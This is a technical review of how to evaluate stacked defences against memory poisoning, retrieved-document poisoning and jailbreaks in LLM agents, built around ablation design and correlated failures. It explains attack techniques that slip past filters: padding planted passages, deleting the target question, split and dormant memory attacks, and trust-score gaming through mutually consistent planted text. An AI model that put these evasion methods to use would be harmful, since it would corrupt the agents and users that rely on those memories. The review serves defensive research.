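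An average can also make a defence's protection look broader than it is. In *MemForm*, A-MemGuard reduced attack success by 8.2 percentage points on average, more than any other defence in the comparison. Most of the improvement came from one kind of attack, path poisoning, whose success rate fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. The success rate of selection poisoning rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.9%.

### What a factorial ablation adds

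A factorial ablation shows how much each control helps on its own, how much protection is lost without it, and how each pair works together. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests all eight combinations of three controls against hostile messages that influence later agents through shared memory. The study planted no false entries, but its design would also suit memory poisoning.

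In each pair of runs, the first agent was hostile in one and constructive in the other. The main measure was the resulting difference in the toxicity of later agents' messages, scored from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.130 without controls and 0.006 with all three.

| Control | Solo gain | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the conversation transcript | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Cleaning the memory summary | 0.050 | 0.010 |
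| Fine-tuning the model on the less toxic replies | 0.070 | 0.005 |

The large drop from gain to loss can occur even if the controls don't duplicate each other, because each has less toxicity to remove once the others have reduced it. Alone, the three controls left 24%, 62% and 46% of the original toxicity. If each removed the same share of what the others left as it does alone, toxicity would be about 0.009. The measured 0.006 is within one standard error of that, so the controls behave almost as if they were independent.

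Wang and colleagues conclude that each control is necessary. Their results support this well for cleaning the transcript, but less well for fine-tuning, because the loss from removing it is about the size of that loss's standard error. Fine-tuning also lowered the toxicity of the worst messages, which is better evidence for keeping it. But the stack did no better with fine-tuning than without it on a separate measure of influence through summaries that a toxicity filter would accept.

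The number of combinations in a full factorial ablation doubles with each added pass. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) reports an ablation of an unrelated system with four components. The paper rejects the usual design of removing one component at a time, because it cannot reveal components that help only in combination. The experiment tested eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that the effect of each component could not be confused with the joint effect of any two.

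Using only eight runs saves work, but it cannot separate the joint effect of one pair of components from that of the other two, and the overlap between passes is a joint effect of this kind. Running the baseline, the full stack, each pass alone and the stack without each pass measures how much each pass overlaps with the rest of the stack. This takes 2n + 2 runs for n passes, which is 10 runs for four passes and 12 for five. Testing every combination of five passes would take 32.

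### Defences that detect how the test was made

Even a factorial ablation can mislead if all the test attacks share a feature that real attacks need not have. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) studied filters that screen retrieved documents before a language model reads them. They found that PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. A filter can therefore do well by looking for the question, without detecting anything false.

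In a survey of 21 published evaluations of defences, eight demonstrably used planted passages containing the question, and five used passages with some other giveaway, such as repetition or unusual length. Twelve of the 21 did not report how many harmless documents the defence blocked at the setting it would use in practice.

To measure the effect, Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's planted passages and changed nothing else. The system still retrieved 93% of the passages for their target questions, so the attack remained usable. Their own version of RAGuard, a published filter that shares its name with another defence, missed 19% of the original passages and 76% of the edited ones. A simple detector that did little more than look for the question missed none of the original passages but 88% of the edited ones.

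In a collection of medical abstracts, the planted passages were also much shorter than the genuine documents, and a detector that only counted words separated them perfectly. Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted passages to a normal length with either ordinary sentences or shuffled words. The shuffled words were a control, because ordinary sentences could also fool a detector by making a passage look more natural. Two of the filters missed many passages padded with ordinary sentences but caught all those padded with shuffled words, so the extra length was not what fooled them.

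They also built their own detector and ran a leave-one-out ablation, removing one group of features at a time. The detector missed the following shares of planted medical passages.

| Features removed | Original attack | Padded with shuffled words | Padded, and question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Document length | 0% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Overlap with the question | 0% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
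| Wording | 0% | 71.3% | 99.0% |
| Comparison with other retrieved documents | 0% | 99.1% | 100% |

The detector's features look fully redundant on the original attack because they are several ways to detect the same badly disguised passages, so removing any group of features loses nothing. Once the passages are padded, removing the length features makes the detector far better, because it had learned to treat longer documents as safe. When both giveaways are removed from the passages, every version of the detector fails. But the system then retrieved only 18% of the planted passages, so this last attack would often have failed even without a defence.

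Different giveaways mattered in different collections. Removing the question raised the detector's miss rate by 1 percentage point on the medical documents and 42 points on the financial ones, while padding raised it by 98 points on the medical documents and 1 point on the financial ones. An edit that makes detection collapse is good evidence that the detector relied on the giveaway it removed, so Kumar and Sahaym go too far in concluding that "a single ablation is never evidence". They are right about an edit that changes nothing, because the detector may be relying on another giveaway.

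The study used only 40 test questions in each of four document collections, and the researchers' own versions of most of the filters. A different type of model trained on the same features still caught every padded passage, so part of the collapse came from their particular detector. Agent memories differ from document collections, but the same problem could affect memory defences. MutMem's classifier looks for several entries with an opening that resembles a question, and Saidi tested it on PoisonedRAG. Repeating the ablation without those openings would show how much of the protection depended on them.

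### Equal false positives and a useful memory

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* shows another way a result can mislead. Researchers often summarise a detector by how reliably it ranks attacks as more suspicious than harmless documents, but a detector that ranks well can still miss most attacks at its chosen threshold. On the passages padded with shuffled words, Kumar and Sahaym's detector still ranked a planted passage above a genuine one about 95% of the time, yet at its chosen threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted passages. When they reset the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of genuine documents, it missed 32.1%.

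Removing a pass also changes how many harmless entries the stack blocks, so an ablation that leaves the thresholds unchanged can overstate how much protection that pass adds. Suppose each of three passes blocks a different 2% of harmless entries. The full stack blocks 6%, and a stack with one pass removed blocks 4%. Making the remaining two passes strict enough to block 6% as well might recover some of the lost protection.

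Attack success can fall when a useful part of a defence is removed. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that blocks harmful requests and remembers earlier attacks alongside similar harmless requests. Each memory includes criteria for what to block and what to allow. On a benchmark of agent tasks, removing these criteria lowered attack success from 25.9% to 19.4%, but raised the share of harmless tasks refused from 6.3% to 20.5%. The guard became stricter but no better at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones. Attack success alone would have suggested that the criteria made the guard worse.

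In the extreme case, a defence that rejects everything beats no defence on attack success, and so does any version with one pass removed that still rejects everything. Sunil and colleagues came close to this when their defence rejected all 23 candidate entries. Kumar and Sahaym found another example in the released code of TrustRAG, a defence that removes groups of similar passages. Among the top five passages retrieved under the original PoisonedRAG attack, it removed 99% of the planted ones. But for 84 of 100 questions it left the model with no documents, usually because all five had been planted.

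An experimenter therefore needs to measure whether the agent still does its work, both with and without an attack. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) measures how useful an agent's memory is during poisoning. When plainly worded false statements made up 1.2% of the stored text, the memory lost two thirds of its usefulness. A screen at the write step did not flag them, and giving more weight to trusted sources made no detectable difference. The paper argues that attack success is the wrong main measure because it cannot distinguish a memory that resisted an attack from one the attack made useless.

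The choice of harmless entries also matters. In the same experiments, excluding everything from untrusted sources looked like a good defence when those sources contained nothing the agent needed. A fair test must include useful entries from the sources that a pass is likely to mark as untrusted.

### A baseline others can reproduce

Every solo gain is measured against the no-defence baseline. If the experimenter overestimates the baseline by ten points, each solo gain rises by ten points while the removal losses stay the same, and the passes appear to overlap more than they do.

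Small differences in method can change the baseline a lot. Earlier attempts to reproduce AgentPoison left its trigger phrase out of the user's requests, and the agent retrieved a planted entry for 25% of those requests. When Gowda included the phrase, as the original attack specifies, the figure was 100%. Researchers cannot always reproduce a published baseline, so they should measure their own when they run an ablation, with the same model, memory and attacks as the defended runs.

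The defences being compared need the same care. In an early draft, Kumar and Sahaym reported that a filter called DRS caught nearly all the planted passages, but only by blocking most of the genuine documents too. They later traced this to their own version of the filter, which they had calibrated on too few documents. The corrected version blocked 3.5% of the genuine medical documents instead of 94.5%, but missed 70% of the planted passages. A comparison that counted only missed passages would have made the faulty version look excellent.

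### Uncertainty about the differences

An ablation compares versions of a defence, so the experimenter has to estimate how uncertain the differences between them are. In *SMSR*, one run of 15 trials gave an attack success rate of 13.3% against signed entries, whereas 450 trials gave 37.8%. These results are consistent, because two successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. But with only 15 trials, a pass could easily appear to provide 20 percentage points of protection that it doesn't.

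Testing with more attacks doesn't remove all the uncertainty if a pass relies on a language model. *Ajar* reports that three runs of the same defence on identical input can differ by more than the gap between that defence and the next best one. It applies this caution to its own main results, which come from single runs.

Testing every version on the same attacks makes it easier to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose that 10 of 100 attacks get past the full stack and 16 get past it when one pass is missing. If the 16 include the original ten, six attacks changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. If instead 13 attacks went from failure to success and seven from success to failure, the difference would still be six, but chance would produce one at least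 that large about a quarter of the time. Removing a pass that can only block entries should never make an attack fail, so those seven reversals would also indicate how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

Kumar and Sahaym similarly resample the test questions many times, each time recalculating the difference between two defences on the same questions, which gives an interval for the difference itself. A designer who claims that a pass is redundant needs this interval to be narrow and close to zero, because a non-significant result from a small test doesn't rule out a large loss. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also recommends correcting for the number of comparisons, since an experimenter who removes many passes will sometimes see a difference by chance.

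### An attacker for each version

Comparing the protection each pass adds on its own with the protection lost when it is removed shows how much the passes overlap, and this comparison requires a fixed set of attacks. A claim of robustness requires a separate experiment with an attacker who adapts, to measure how much protection remains when the attacker knows which passes are running.

Each smaller stack needs its own attack, because reusing one designed against the full stack gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. The reused attack may contain awkward wording meant only to evade a pass that has been removed, and a simpler attack might succeed more often. Kumar and Sahaym tuned an attack to their own detector and got 97.7% of planted passages past it, up from 3% for a fixed attack. They then tried the resulting passages on the other filters, but treated those results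 as lower limits because they had not tuned the attack to each filter.

When any pass is missing from the specialised stack, the fixed test gives 40%. But an attacker who adapts to the missing pass would send only the kind of attack that pass guarded against, and would succeed every time. The reduced stack would then be no better than no defence, so the full stack would fail the leave-one-out test.

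### What leave-one-out is good for

Few defence papers will meet all these conditions, and a designer may reasonably reply that a leave-one-out ablation is far better than none. It needs only one run per pass, plus runs of the full stack and the baseline. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* treats it as a basic design and argues that, without an ablation, readers cannot tell a new idea from repackaged old ones. But the paper warns that an ablation does not prove that the components are independent, or that they would help on another benchmark.

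Leave-one-out testing is most useful for finding passes that may be idle, such as four of SENTINEL's five layers in the test against FARMA. But removing a pass can leave protection unchanged for several reasons, including redundant coverage, a weak attack or a coding fault that leaves the pass inactive. Running the pass alone takes little work and narrows these down, because a redundant pass stops attacks on its own, unlike an idle one.

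*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) tests three components of its defence individually. The component that adjusts trust in sources gave exactly the same results as no defence, while a second component gave about the same results as the full stack. Together, these results give good reason to question the trust component. The third component made almost no difference, but it targets injected instructions and this ablation used only mislabelled documents, so judging it would require a test with injected instructions.

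A designer who wants a simpler stack should remove one pass at a time and repeat the ablation after each removal. If two passes stop the same attacks and no other pass does, the ablation will show no loss from removing either one alone, but removing both would let all those attacks through.

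## Whether different defences miss different attacks

An ablation can reveal overlap only among the passes that one designer chose. Benchmarks that run many defences on the same attacks allow a wider comparison and can reveal kinds of attack that every defence handles badly. But a success rate shows only how many attacks a defence misses, not which ones. Two studies outside agent memory record which cases were missed, one for an agent's proposed actions and one for jailbreaks.

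### Direct, split and dormant attacks

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, sort 1,227 attacks on agent memory into three tiers. (The benchmark shares its name with an attack published two months earlier.)

- A direct attack plants one plainly harmful entry, such as a false notice that a company's software service has moved to the attacker's address.
- A split attack plants several entries that mislead only in combination. For example, the attacker might mention in separate conversations that there are two server environments, that the new one is faster, and that it has a certain address.
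- A dormant attack plants an instruction that takes effect only in a particular situation, such as an order to copy the monthly financial report to an outside address.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models with three memory formats and ran every test five times. These are the average attack success rates for some of the defences:

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
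| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Novelty filter at the write step | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Memory sanitisation at the write step | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| Consistency check at the write step | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language model judge at the write step | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |

No defence is best in every tier. The consistency check, which compares a new entry with trusted older ones, stops nearly all direct attacks but misses more than a quarter of dormant ones. Source weighting does best against split attacks but does almost nothing against the other two kinds.

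Source weighting works against split attacks because the agent must retrieve all the pieces together for the attack to succeed. It multiplies each entry's relevance by a trust value, from 1.0 for the original context down to 0.3 for messages from other agents. The agent in these tests retrieved only three entries per request, so a split attack usually fails if the weighting pushes one piece out of the top three. A single planted entry can often stay in the top three despite the lower weight. Without a defence, split attacks succeeded much more often when the agent retrieved more entries, so source weighting would probably give less protection to an agent that retrieved ten.

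Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time checks have "structural blind spots", because a fragment or a dormant instruction looks harmless when the agent stores it. Their results support this better for split attacks than for dormant ones. The language model judge prevented 73% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, 57% of the split attacks and 75% of the dormant ones. More dormant attacks than direct ones got past the judge, but only because more of them succeeded without it. A dormant instruction often contains visible evidence of the attack, such as the outside address in the financial report example, whereas each piece of a split attack may look unremarkable.

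### Three memory defences run together

Gao and colleagues also ran source weighting, the novelty filter and the consistency check together. The overall attack success rate against the combination was 10.7%, about half the rate against the consistency check alone. This is better evidence for combining defences than a comparison with no defence would be, because the consistency check was the most effective of the three on its own.

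The separate results also give a prediction to compare with the stack. For each tier, divide a defence's success rate by the no-defence baseline to get the share of otherwise successful attacks that survive it. If the three defences miss attacks independently within a tier, the stack's success rate is the baseline multiplied by all three shares. For split attacks this gives

51.7% × 0.33 × 0.39 × 0.44 ≈ 2.9%.

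| Attack | Best of the three alone | Stack, if misses were independent | Stack, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.8% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Split | 17.0% | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| Dormant | 27.8% | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| All attacks | 20.1% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

Four times as many split attacks got through as independence predicts, while fewer dormant attacks got through than it predicts. These differences nearly cancel out in the average, so the defences look almost exactly independent in the last row.

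The design of the two write-time filters may explain the result for dormant attacks. The consistency check gives a higher risk score to an entry that shares many words with trusted memories, and the novelty filter gives a higher score to one with many new words. An entry that scores low on one therefore tends to score higher on the other. Littlewood and colleagues warned designers not to assume this kind of negative correlation, but here there is at least some evidence for it.

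Split attacks probably show the opposite pattern because removing any one piece breaks them. All three defences may catch an attack with one conspicuous piece and miss an attack whose pieces are all ordinary. Gao and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They also didn't run the stack with one defence removed, so it isn't clear that all three are needed. The consistency check alone did nearly as well as the full stack against direct attacks. Source weighting did so little against dormant attacks that the two write-time filters alone might have matched the full stack.

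The stack's effect on useful memories is also uncertain. The agent still completed 93.8% of ordinary tasks, but those tasks relied on background information that the two filters admit without checking. In a separate test, the agent needed a genuine update to answer correctly. Rejecting every update kept the attack success rate to 3.7%, lower than the stack's, but the agent answered only 2.2% of the questions correctly. Gao and colleagues don't report testing the stack this way.

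### Attacks that use only true records

The defences in *MemForm* overlap more in the attacks they miss. This benchmark covers five points at which an attacker can influence how an agent forms a memory, and three of its five attacks use only genuine records.

In scope poisoning, the agent draws a rule from a true record and applies it too widely. For example, if a choir rehearses on Tuesdays in term time and on Thursdays in the holidays, an agent that has seen only the holiday notes may conclude that rehearsals are always on Thursdays. In selection poisoning, the attacker influences which records the agent keeps, for instance by getting it to discard the term-time notes. In path poisoning, the agent keeps the same records but processes them in an order that gives the wrong ones more influence.

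*MemForm* gives results for five defences, each run alone on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They are a keyword filter, a memory sanitiser, a language model judge, Task Shield (which checks for alignment with the user's task) and A-MemGuard (which compares what several memories lead to).

The results don't show what the five defences would achieve together, but they suggest a limit. At best, each defence would stop different attacks, and their separate reductions would add up. For evidence poisoning, the reductions were 0, 0, 0.9, 5.5 and 2.3 percentage points, a total of 8.7, which would lower the attack success rate from 66.2% to 57.5%.

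| Attack | What the attacker changes | No defence | Best single defence | Best case for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The stored entry itself | 31.7% | 30.3% | 29.3% |
| Evidence | Some records in the agent's history | 66.2% | 60.7% | 57.5% |
| Scope | The situations that the records cover | 70.4% | 63.8% | 58.6% |
| Selection | Which records the agent keeps | 68.9% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
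| Path | The order in which the agent processes them | 56.8% | 21.4% | 12.8% |

Only path poisoning has a defence that works well, A-MemGuard. For evidence, scope and selection poisoning, more than half of the attacks would still succeed even if five defences each blocked different ones.

This limit could fail in two ways. Defences that each weaken an attack without stopping it can achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, as the two layers of TRIS did. A defence may also stop more attacks than its net reduction indicates if it causes others to succeed. Such reversals could explain the small rise in selection poisoning under A-MemGuard. Neither effect seems likely to close gaps this large, but only testing the defences together could show whether they do.

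Another filter that reads the stored text is unlikely to help against selection poisoning, because each retained record is true. The useful evidence is in the records the agent discarded. The DeepSeek agent behaved correctly in 96.2% of the selection tests when it formed its memory from all the records, and in 28.8% when it used the attacker's selection. This comparison isn't entirely fair, since the full set also gives the agent more information. Still, a check that could compare the retained records with the full set would have evidence that the five defences lack.

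*Injection-Execution Dissociation*, a May 2026 study, reports another gap that several defences share. Five defences gave no protection against an attack that succeeded 88.6% of the time without them. Another defence worked on eight of nine models. One model's baseline did not reproduce, so any protection measured for that model is doubtful.

The memory benchmarks give some evidence that different defences catch different attacks, and stronger evidence that they miss some of the same ones. Gao and colleagues ran every defence on the same cases and kept the agents' responses, so a researcher with those records could work out which attacks get past both defences in each pair without rerunning the agents.

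### Counting how many layers a stack is worth

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, makes this kind of calculation for checks that inspect an agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. Yang collected verdicts from one rule layer and four language model judges on 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The rule layer searches the text of each action for 174 patterns. No attacker adapted to the checks.

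Two pairs with similar separate miss rates had very different joint miss rates.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate, if independent | Joint miss rate, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

To compare stacks whose members differ in accuracy, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent" layers. The measure answers the question of how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. Let g be the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The number of layers n is then the solution of

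gⁿ = joint miss rate, or n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n is about 1.32. The second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent one would. For the rule layer and the judge, n is about 2.06, slightly more than it would be for two independent layers.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two judges were worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge was worth between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges were worth only 1.65 layers and jointly missed 19 of the 560 actions, while the rule layer with a single judge missed between 7 and 14. In these figures, actions that a check referred to a human instead of blocking count as missed.

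The number has to be read alongside its lowest possible value, which Yang calls the floor. The floor is 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. For the earlier example of a pass that misses 10% of attacks and a weaker one that misses 40% and adds nothing, the formula gives

ln(0.1) / ln(0.2) ≈ 1.43.

For Yang's pairs the floors were between 1.01 and 1.17, so unequal miss rates do not explain the difference between the two groups.

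The same formula can summarise the memory stack that Gao and colleagues tested, using the share of otherwise successful attacks that got past each defence. Against split attacks, the three defences were worth about 1.6 layers, with a floor of 1.2. Against dormant attacks they were worth about 3.5, more than three because their misses coincided less often than independent misses would. The figure for direct attacks is 3.1, but it is a poor guide to overlap because the consistency check stopped so many of these attacks that the floor was already 2.8.

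### Accuracy alone does not predict what a pass adds

Yang shows why the check that misses least when tested alone can be the wrong one to add to a stack of three judges. The following table shows how many actions each candidate caught that the three judges had missed. It adds up the results for all four ways of choosing three judges from four, so it counts some actions more than once.

| Added to three judges | Actions missed when used alone | Extra actions caught |
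|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge (average) | 13.3% | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge were about equally accurate alone, but the rule layer caught four times as many of the actions the other judges had missed.

The extra cloud rules are an even clearer case, because they reduced the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but added no protection to the stack as a whole. In the collection of actions where they had most of their effect, all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. A team that improves a memory filter on well-known attacks could likewise raise the filter's score without protecting the agent any better.

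A different mechanism isn't enough by itself either. The list of 50 patterns also works without a language model, but it misses so much that it adds little. The keyword filter in *MemForm* is an extreme example. It works very differently from a language model judge, but its results were the same as with no defence for all five kinds of attack.

Even the full rule layer worked well only on actions its designers had prepared for. It missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of Yang's three collections. The developers had used one of these to tune the rules and the other to find gaps, which they then filled with new rules. In the third collection, which covers cloud services and other areas outside the default rules, it missed 52.9%. If a defence misses half of all attacks, and its misses are independent of another defence's, it still lets through half of the attacks the other one misses.

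This changes which stack is better. The rule layer paired with a judge did significantly better than a pair of judges in all 12 comparisons on one of the familiar collections, but did better in only one of 12 on the unfamiliar collection.

### How stable the difference between rules and judges is

Yang's main result comes from pooling all three collections. Within each collection, the rule layer's pairs still had higher values than the judges' pairs, but the uncertainty intervals largely overlapped. Yang also specified in advance a test of whether the rule layer and the judges were close enough to independent, and no pair passed. The data therefore show no detectable correlation between the rule layer and the judges, which is weaker than showing that they are independent.

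Mixing mechanisms also helped more than adding a judge on another team's set of 558 risky scripts, but by much less than in the main results. Every check missed most of the scripts. On a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence, pairs that included the rule layer scored between 0.43 and 0.49, while pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19.

Using judges from different companies did not have the same benefit. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek to those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each pair that included the DeepSeek judge was worth between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, no better than two judges from the same company. A memory defence that checks entries with models from two companies may therefore gain little from the second model.

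Some of this correlation comes from actions that are hard for every judge, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses. The estimate depends heavily on which other checks Yang uses to measure difficulty, so it doesn't establish whether the judges also share a more specific weakness.

The pattern of overlap was more stable than the separate miss rates. Repeating the test with an older version of one judge reduced its misses from 95 to 21. In the repeat, two judges together were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule layer with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18. A designer who replaces the model behind a pass should therefore expect to remeasure its miss rate, even if the broad choice of mechanisms still makes sense.

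How doubtful cases are counted also affects the comparison. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the human stops all of them and 9.8% if nobody reviews them. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether referrals counted as catches, and counting them that way always favoured the judge that referred more cases. The same problem applies to memory defences that quarantine entries or send them for review, so an evaluation should give both figures unless it includes the reviewer.

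### Three quantities called diversity

Yang gave every check the same text, so the results describe joint misses on a fixed set of actions. Studies that tailor a separate attack to each defence measure something else. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that researchers often treat as one:

- Can an attacker reach the same goals past each safeguard, using a different text for each?
- Does the same text get past both safeguards?
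- How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled stack?

They studied all three with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. One safeguard is a guard model that classifies prompts and responses, two are filters for unusual text, and two are probes that read the model's internal activations. The other two are a system prompt that encourages refusals and a method that gives the model altered copies of the prompt and compares its answers. The attack surrounds one of 100 harmful requests with ordinary sentences, then keeps and varies the versions that work best.

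To test whether different texts get past different safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and compared the requests that succeeded. The correlations between safeguards looked high, ranging from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model.

Two runs of the attack can succeed on the same requests even when the model has no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model three times with different random choices, and the average correlation between runs was 0.62. Five pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the variation between the runs. So the experiment gives no evidence that any particular pair of safeguards fails together because of how the two work.

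This is probably because some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. With agent memory, two passes could likewise appear to share a weakness only because the agent tends to believe certain false entries and ignore others. Repeating the attack without a defence would show how much agreement to expect from that tendency alone.

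The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. These were low because the guard model stopped nearly every attack, which left few misses to correlate, so they aren't evidence that it misses unusually different attacks from the other defences.

### Safeguards that agree because they do nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on one set of 800 attack prompts to find out whether the same text gets past two of them. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1, which on its face means that they always fail together.

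Neither safeguard blocked any of the 800 prompts. Both passed on the model's own responses, so they succeeded and failed on the same prompts as the unprotected model. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts, and the guard model blocked 786. The correlations mainly reflected how often each safeguard intervened, rather than whether two active safeguards shared a weakness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in these comparisons. If a safeguard's results match those of the unprotected model, its correlation with other safeguards is not evidence of how it works. This check would be easy to add to a memory benchmark, where it would identify passes such as that of the keyword filter in *MemForm*.

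A defence often blocks nothing because of its threshold. The filter that blocked none of the 800 prompts caught every prompt in a different attack, which adds a string of unnatural text, even with its threshold set to block only 1% of ordinary instructions. It may be useful alongside other defences against that attack, although it adds nothing against fluent prompts.

### The assembled stack did worse than its parts suggested

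Because the guard model stopped almost everything, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. They counted the requests that had succeeded against all six when each was attacked separately, and from this they predicted an attack success rate of 47% for the combined stack. When they attacked the stack directly, the rate was 57%.

Against the strongest safeguard alone, 65% of attacks succeeded. Using all six safeguards together lowered that by about 7 percentage points, although their separate results had suggested a drop of 17. Four pairs of safeguards were also tested, and each did no better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

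The prediction was too low because it treated a failed attack as proof that the safeguard could stop that request. A search that fails once may succeed if repeated, and each of the six searches was another chance for a failure to count in the stack's favour. The requests that succeeded also varied between runs with no safeguards. Combining results from separate attacks can therefore make a stack look stronger even if some of its safeguards do nothing.

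Combining the safeguards also created new false refusals. The full stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% expected from the separate results. No safeguard had refused the additional prompts when tested alone. Two of the safeguards change the text that the model works from, and later safeguards then react to the altered text or its effects.

If the safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently, the stack would have refused 81%. That is close to the measured rate, even though the separate results show that their refusals overlapped, because interactions between the safeguards happened to add about as many refusals as the overlap removed. A prediction can therefore be close to the measured rate even when it assumes the wrong account of how the safeguards work together.

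Memory defences can interact in similar ways when combined. Source weighting changes which entries reach the model, sanitisation can change their wording, and the result of a consensus check on an entry depends on which other entries arrive with it.

The guard model's effectiveness depends on the attack. It reduced the success rate of the sentence-based attack from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites its own prompts. This attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

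## Attacks designed against the whole stack

An attacker who knows every protection in the stack will look for the attack that the whole stack handles worst, so average results against a fixed set of attacks are a poor guide to how well the stack will protect against that attacker. Measuring that protection requires an attack designed against the combined defence. One such attack beat a stack of six jailbreak safeguards more often than their separate results had suggested. For planted text, a detailed example comes from a defence that protects document retrieval, not agent memory.

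### TriShieldRAG's three rings

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, describe a defence with three passes, which they call rings:

- The ingest screen examines each document separately before the document enters the collection. It looks for repetitive wording and for patterns typical of planted passages, and blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more.
- The trust ranking reorders the documents that the system retrieves for a question, and drops those with a trust score below 0.35.
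- The model vote gives the remaining documents to Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2. It accepts an answer if enough of the models agree. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and holds one more vote.

Mohanty and colleagues expected the rings to protect independently because each works at a different stage and uses a different signal. A planted document would have to look ordinary, appear trustworthy alongside other documents and mislead several models. They chose models from three companies, trained on different data, because text that misled one might not mislead the others.

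They tested the defence with the passages released with PoisonedRAG, five for each of 100 questions. The system retrieved five documents per question from one of two large collections, Natural Questions or HotpotQA. In the adapted version of the attack, the false claims stayed the same and only the formatting of the documents changed. These are the average attack success rates over three or four runs:

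| Collection | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, three rings | Adapted attack, no defence | Adapted attack, three rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79% | 1% | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 89% | 10% | 86% | 85% |

The ingest screen provided nearly all the protection against the fixed attack. On Natural Questions, it blocked the planted documents for 99 of the 100 questions. But each of those documents scored exactly 0.5, the minimum for blocking, and the whole score came from one surface feature that PoisonedRAG's passages share. The adapted attack left that feature out, and all 500 documents got past the screen. The attacker needed only a description of the defence, not computation or access to the retrieval system.

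Mohanty and colleagues found the weakness because they recorded each ring's verdict on every question. The overall result alone, a fall from 79% to 1% against the fixed attack, would have suggested that all three rings worked.

They conclude that the defence made matters worse on Natural Questions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it gave no useful protection. Every run used the same 100 questions, so repeating the runs shows only how much the models' answers vary. The six-point rise also did not recur on HotpotQA.

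### Why the trust ranking and the model vote failed together

Once planted documents pass the ingest screen, the other two rings both depend on the same retrieved set. The trust ranking computes

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance,

where consistency measures how many of a document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents. This should favour genuine documents as long as they outnumber the planted ones. But passages written to support one false claim share many words, so several of them make each other look consistent.

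Suppose a planted document has a consistency of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.8, while a genuine one has 0.4 and 0.6. If the system identifies the planted document's source as bad, it sets the source value to 0.1, and the document's trust is 0.045 + 0.315 + 0.16 = 0.52. The genuine document comes from an unknown source, with a value of 0.5, so its trust is 0.225 + 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.485. The planted document ranks higher despite its low source value.

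The experiment supplied the defence with labels marking every planted document as poisoned. Mohanty and colleagues call this unrealistic, since a system that could identify planted documents would hardly need the defence. Planted documents with an ordinary source label would score 0.18 higher on trust.

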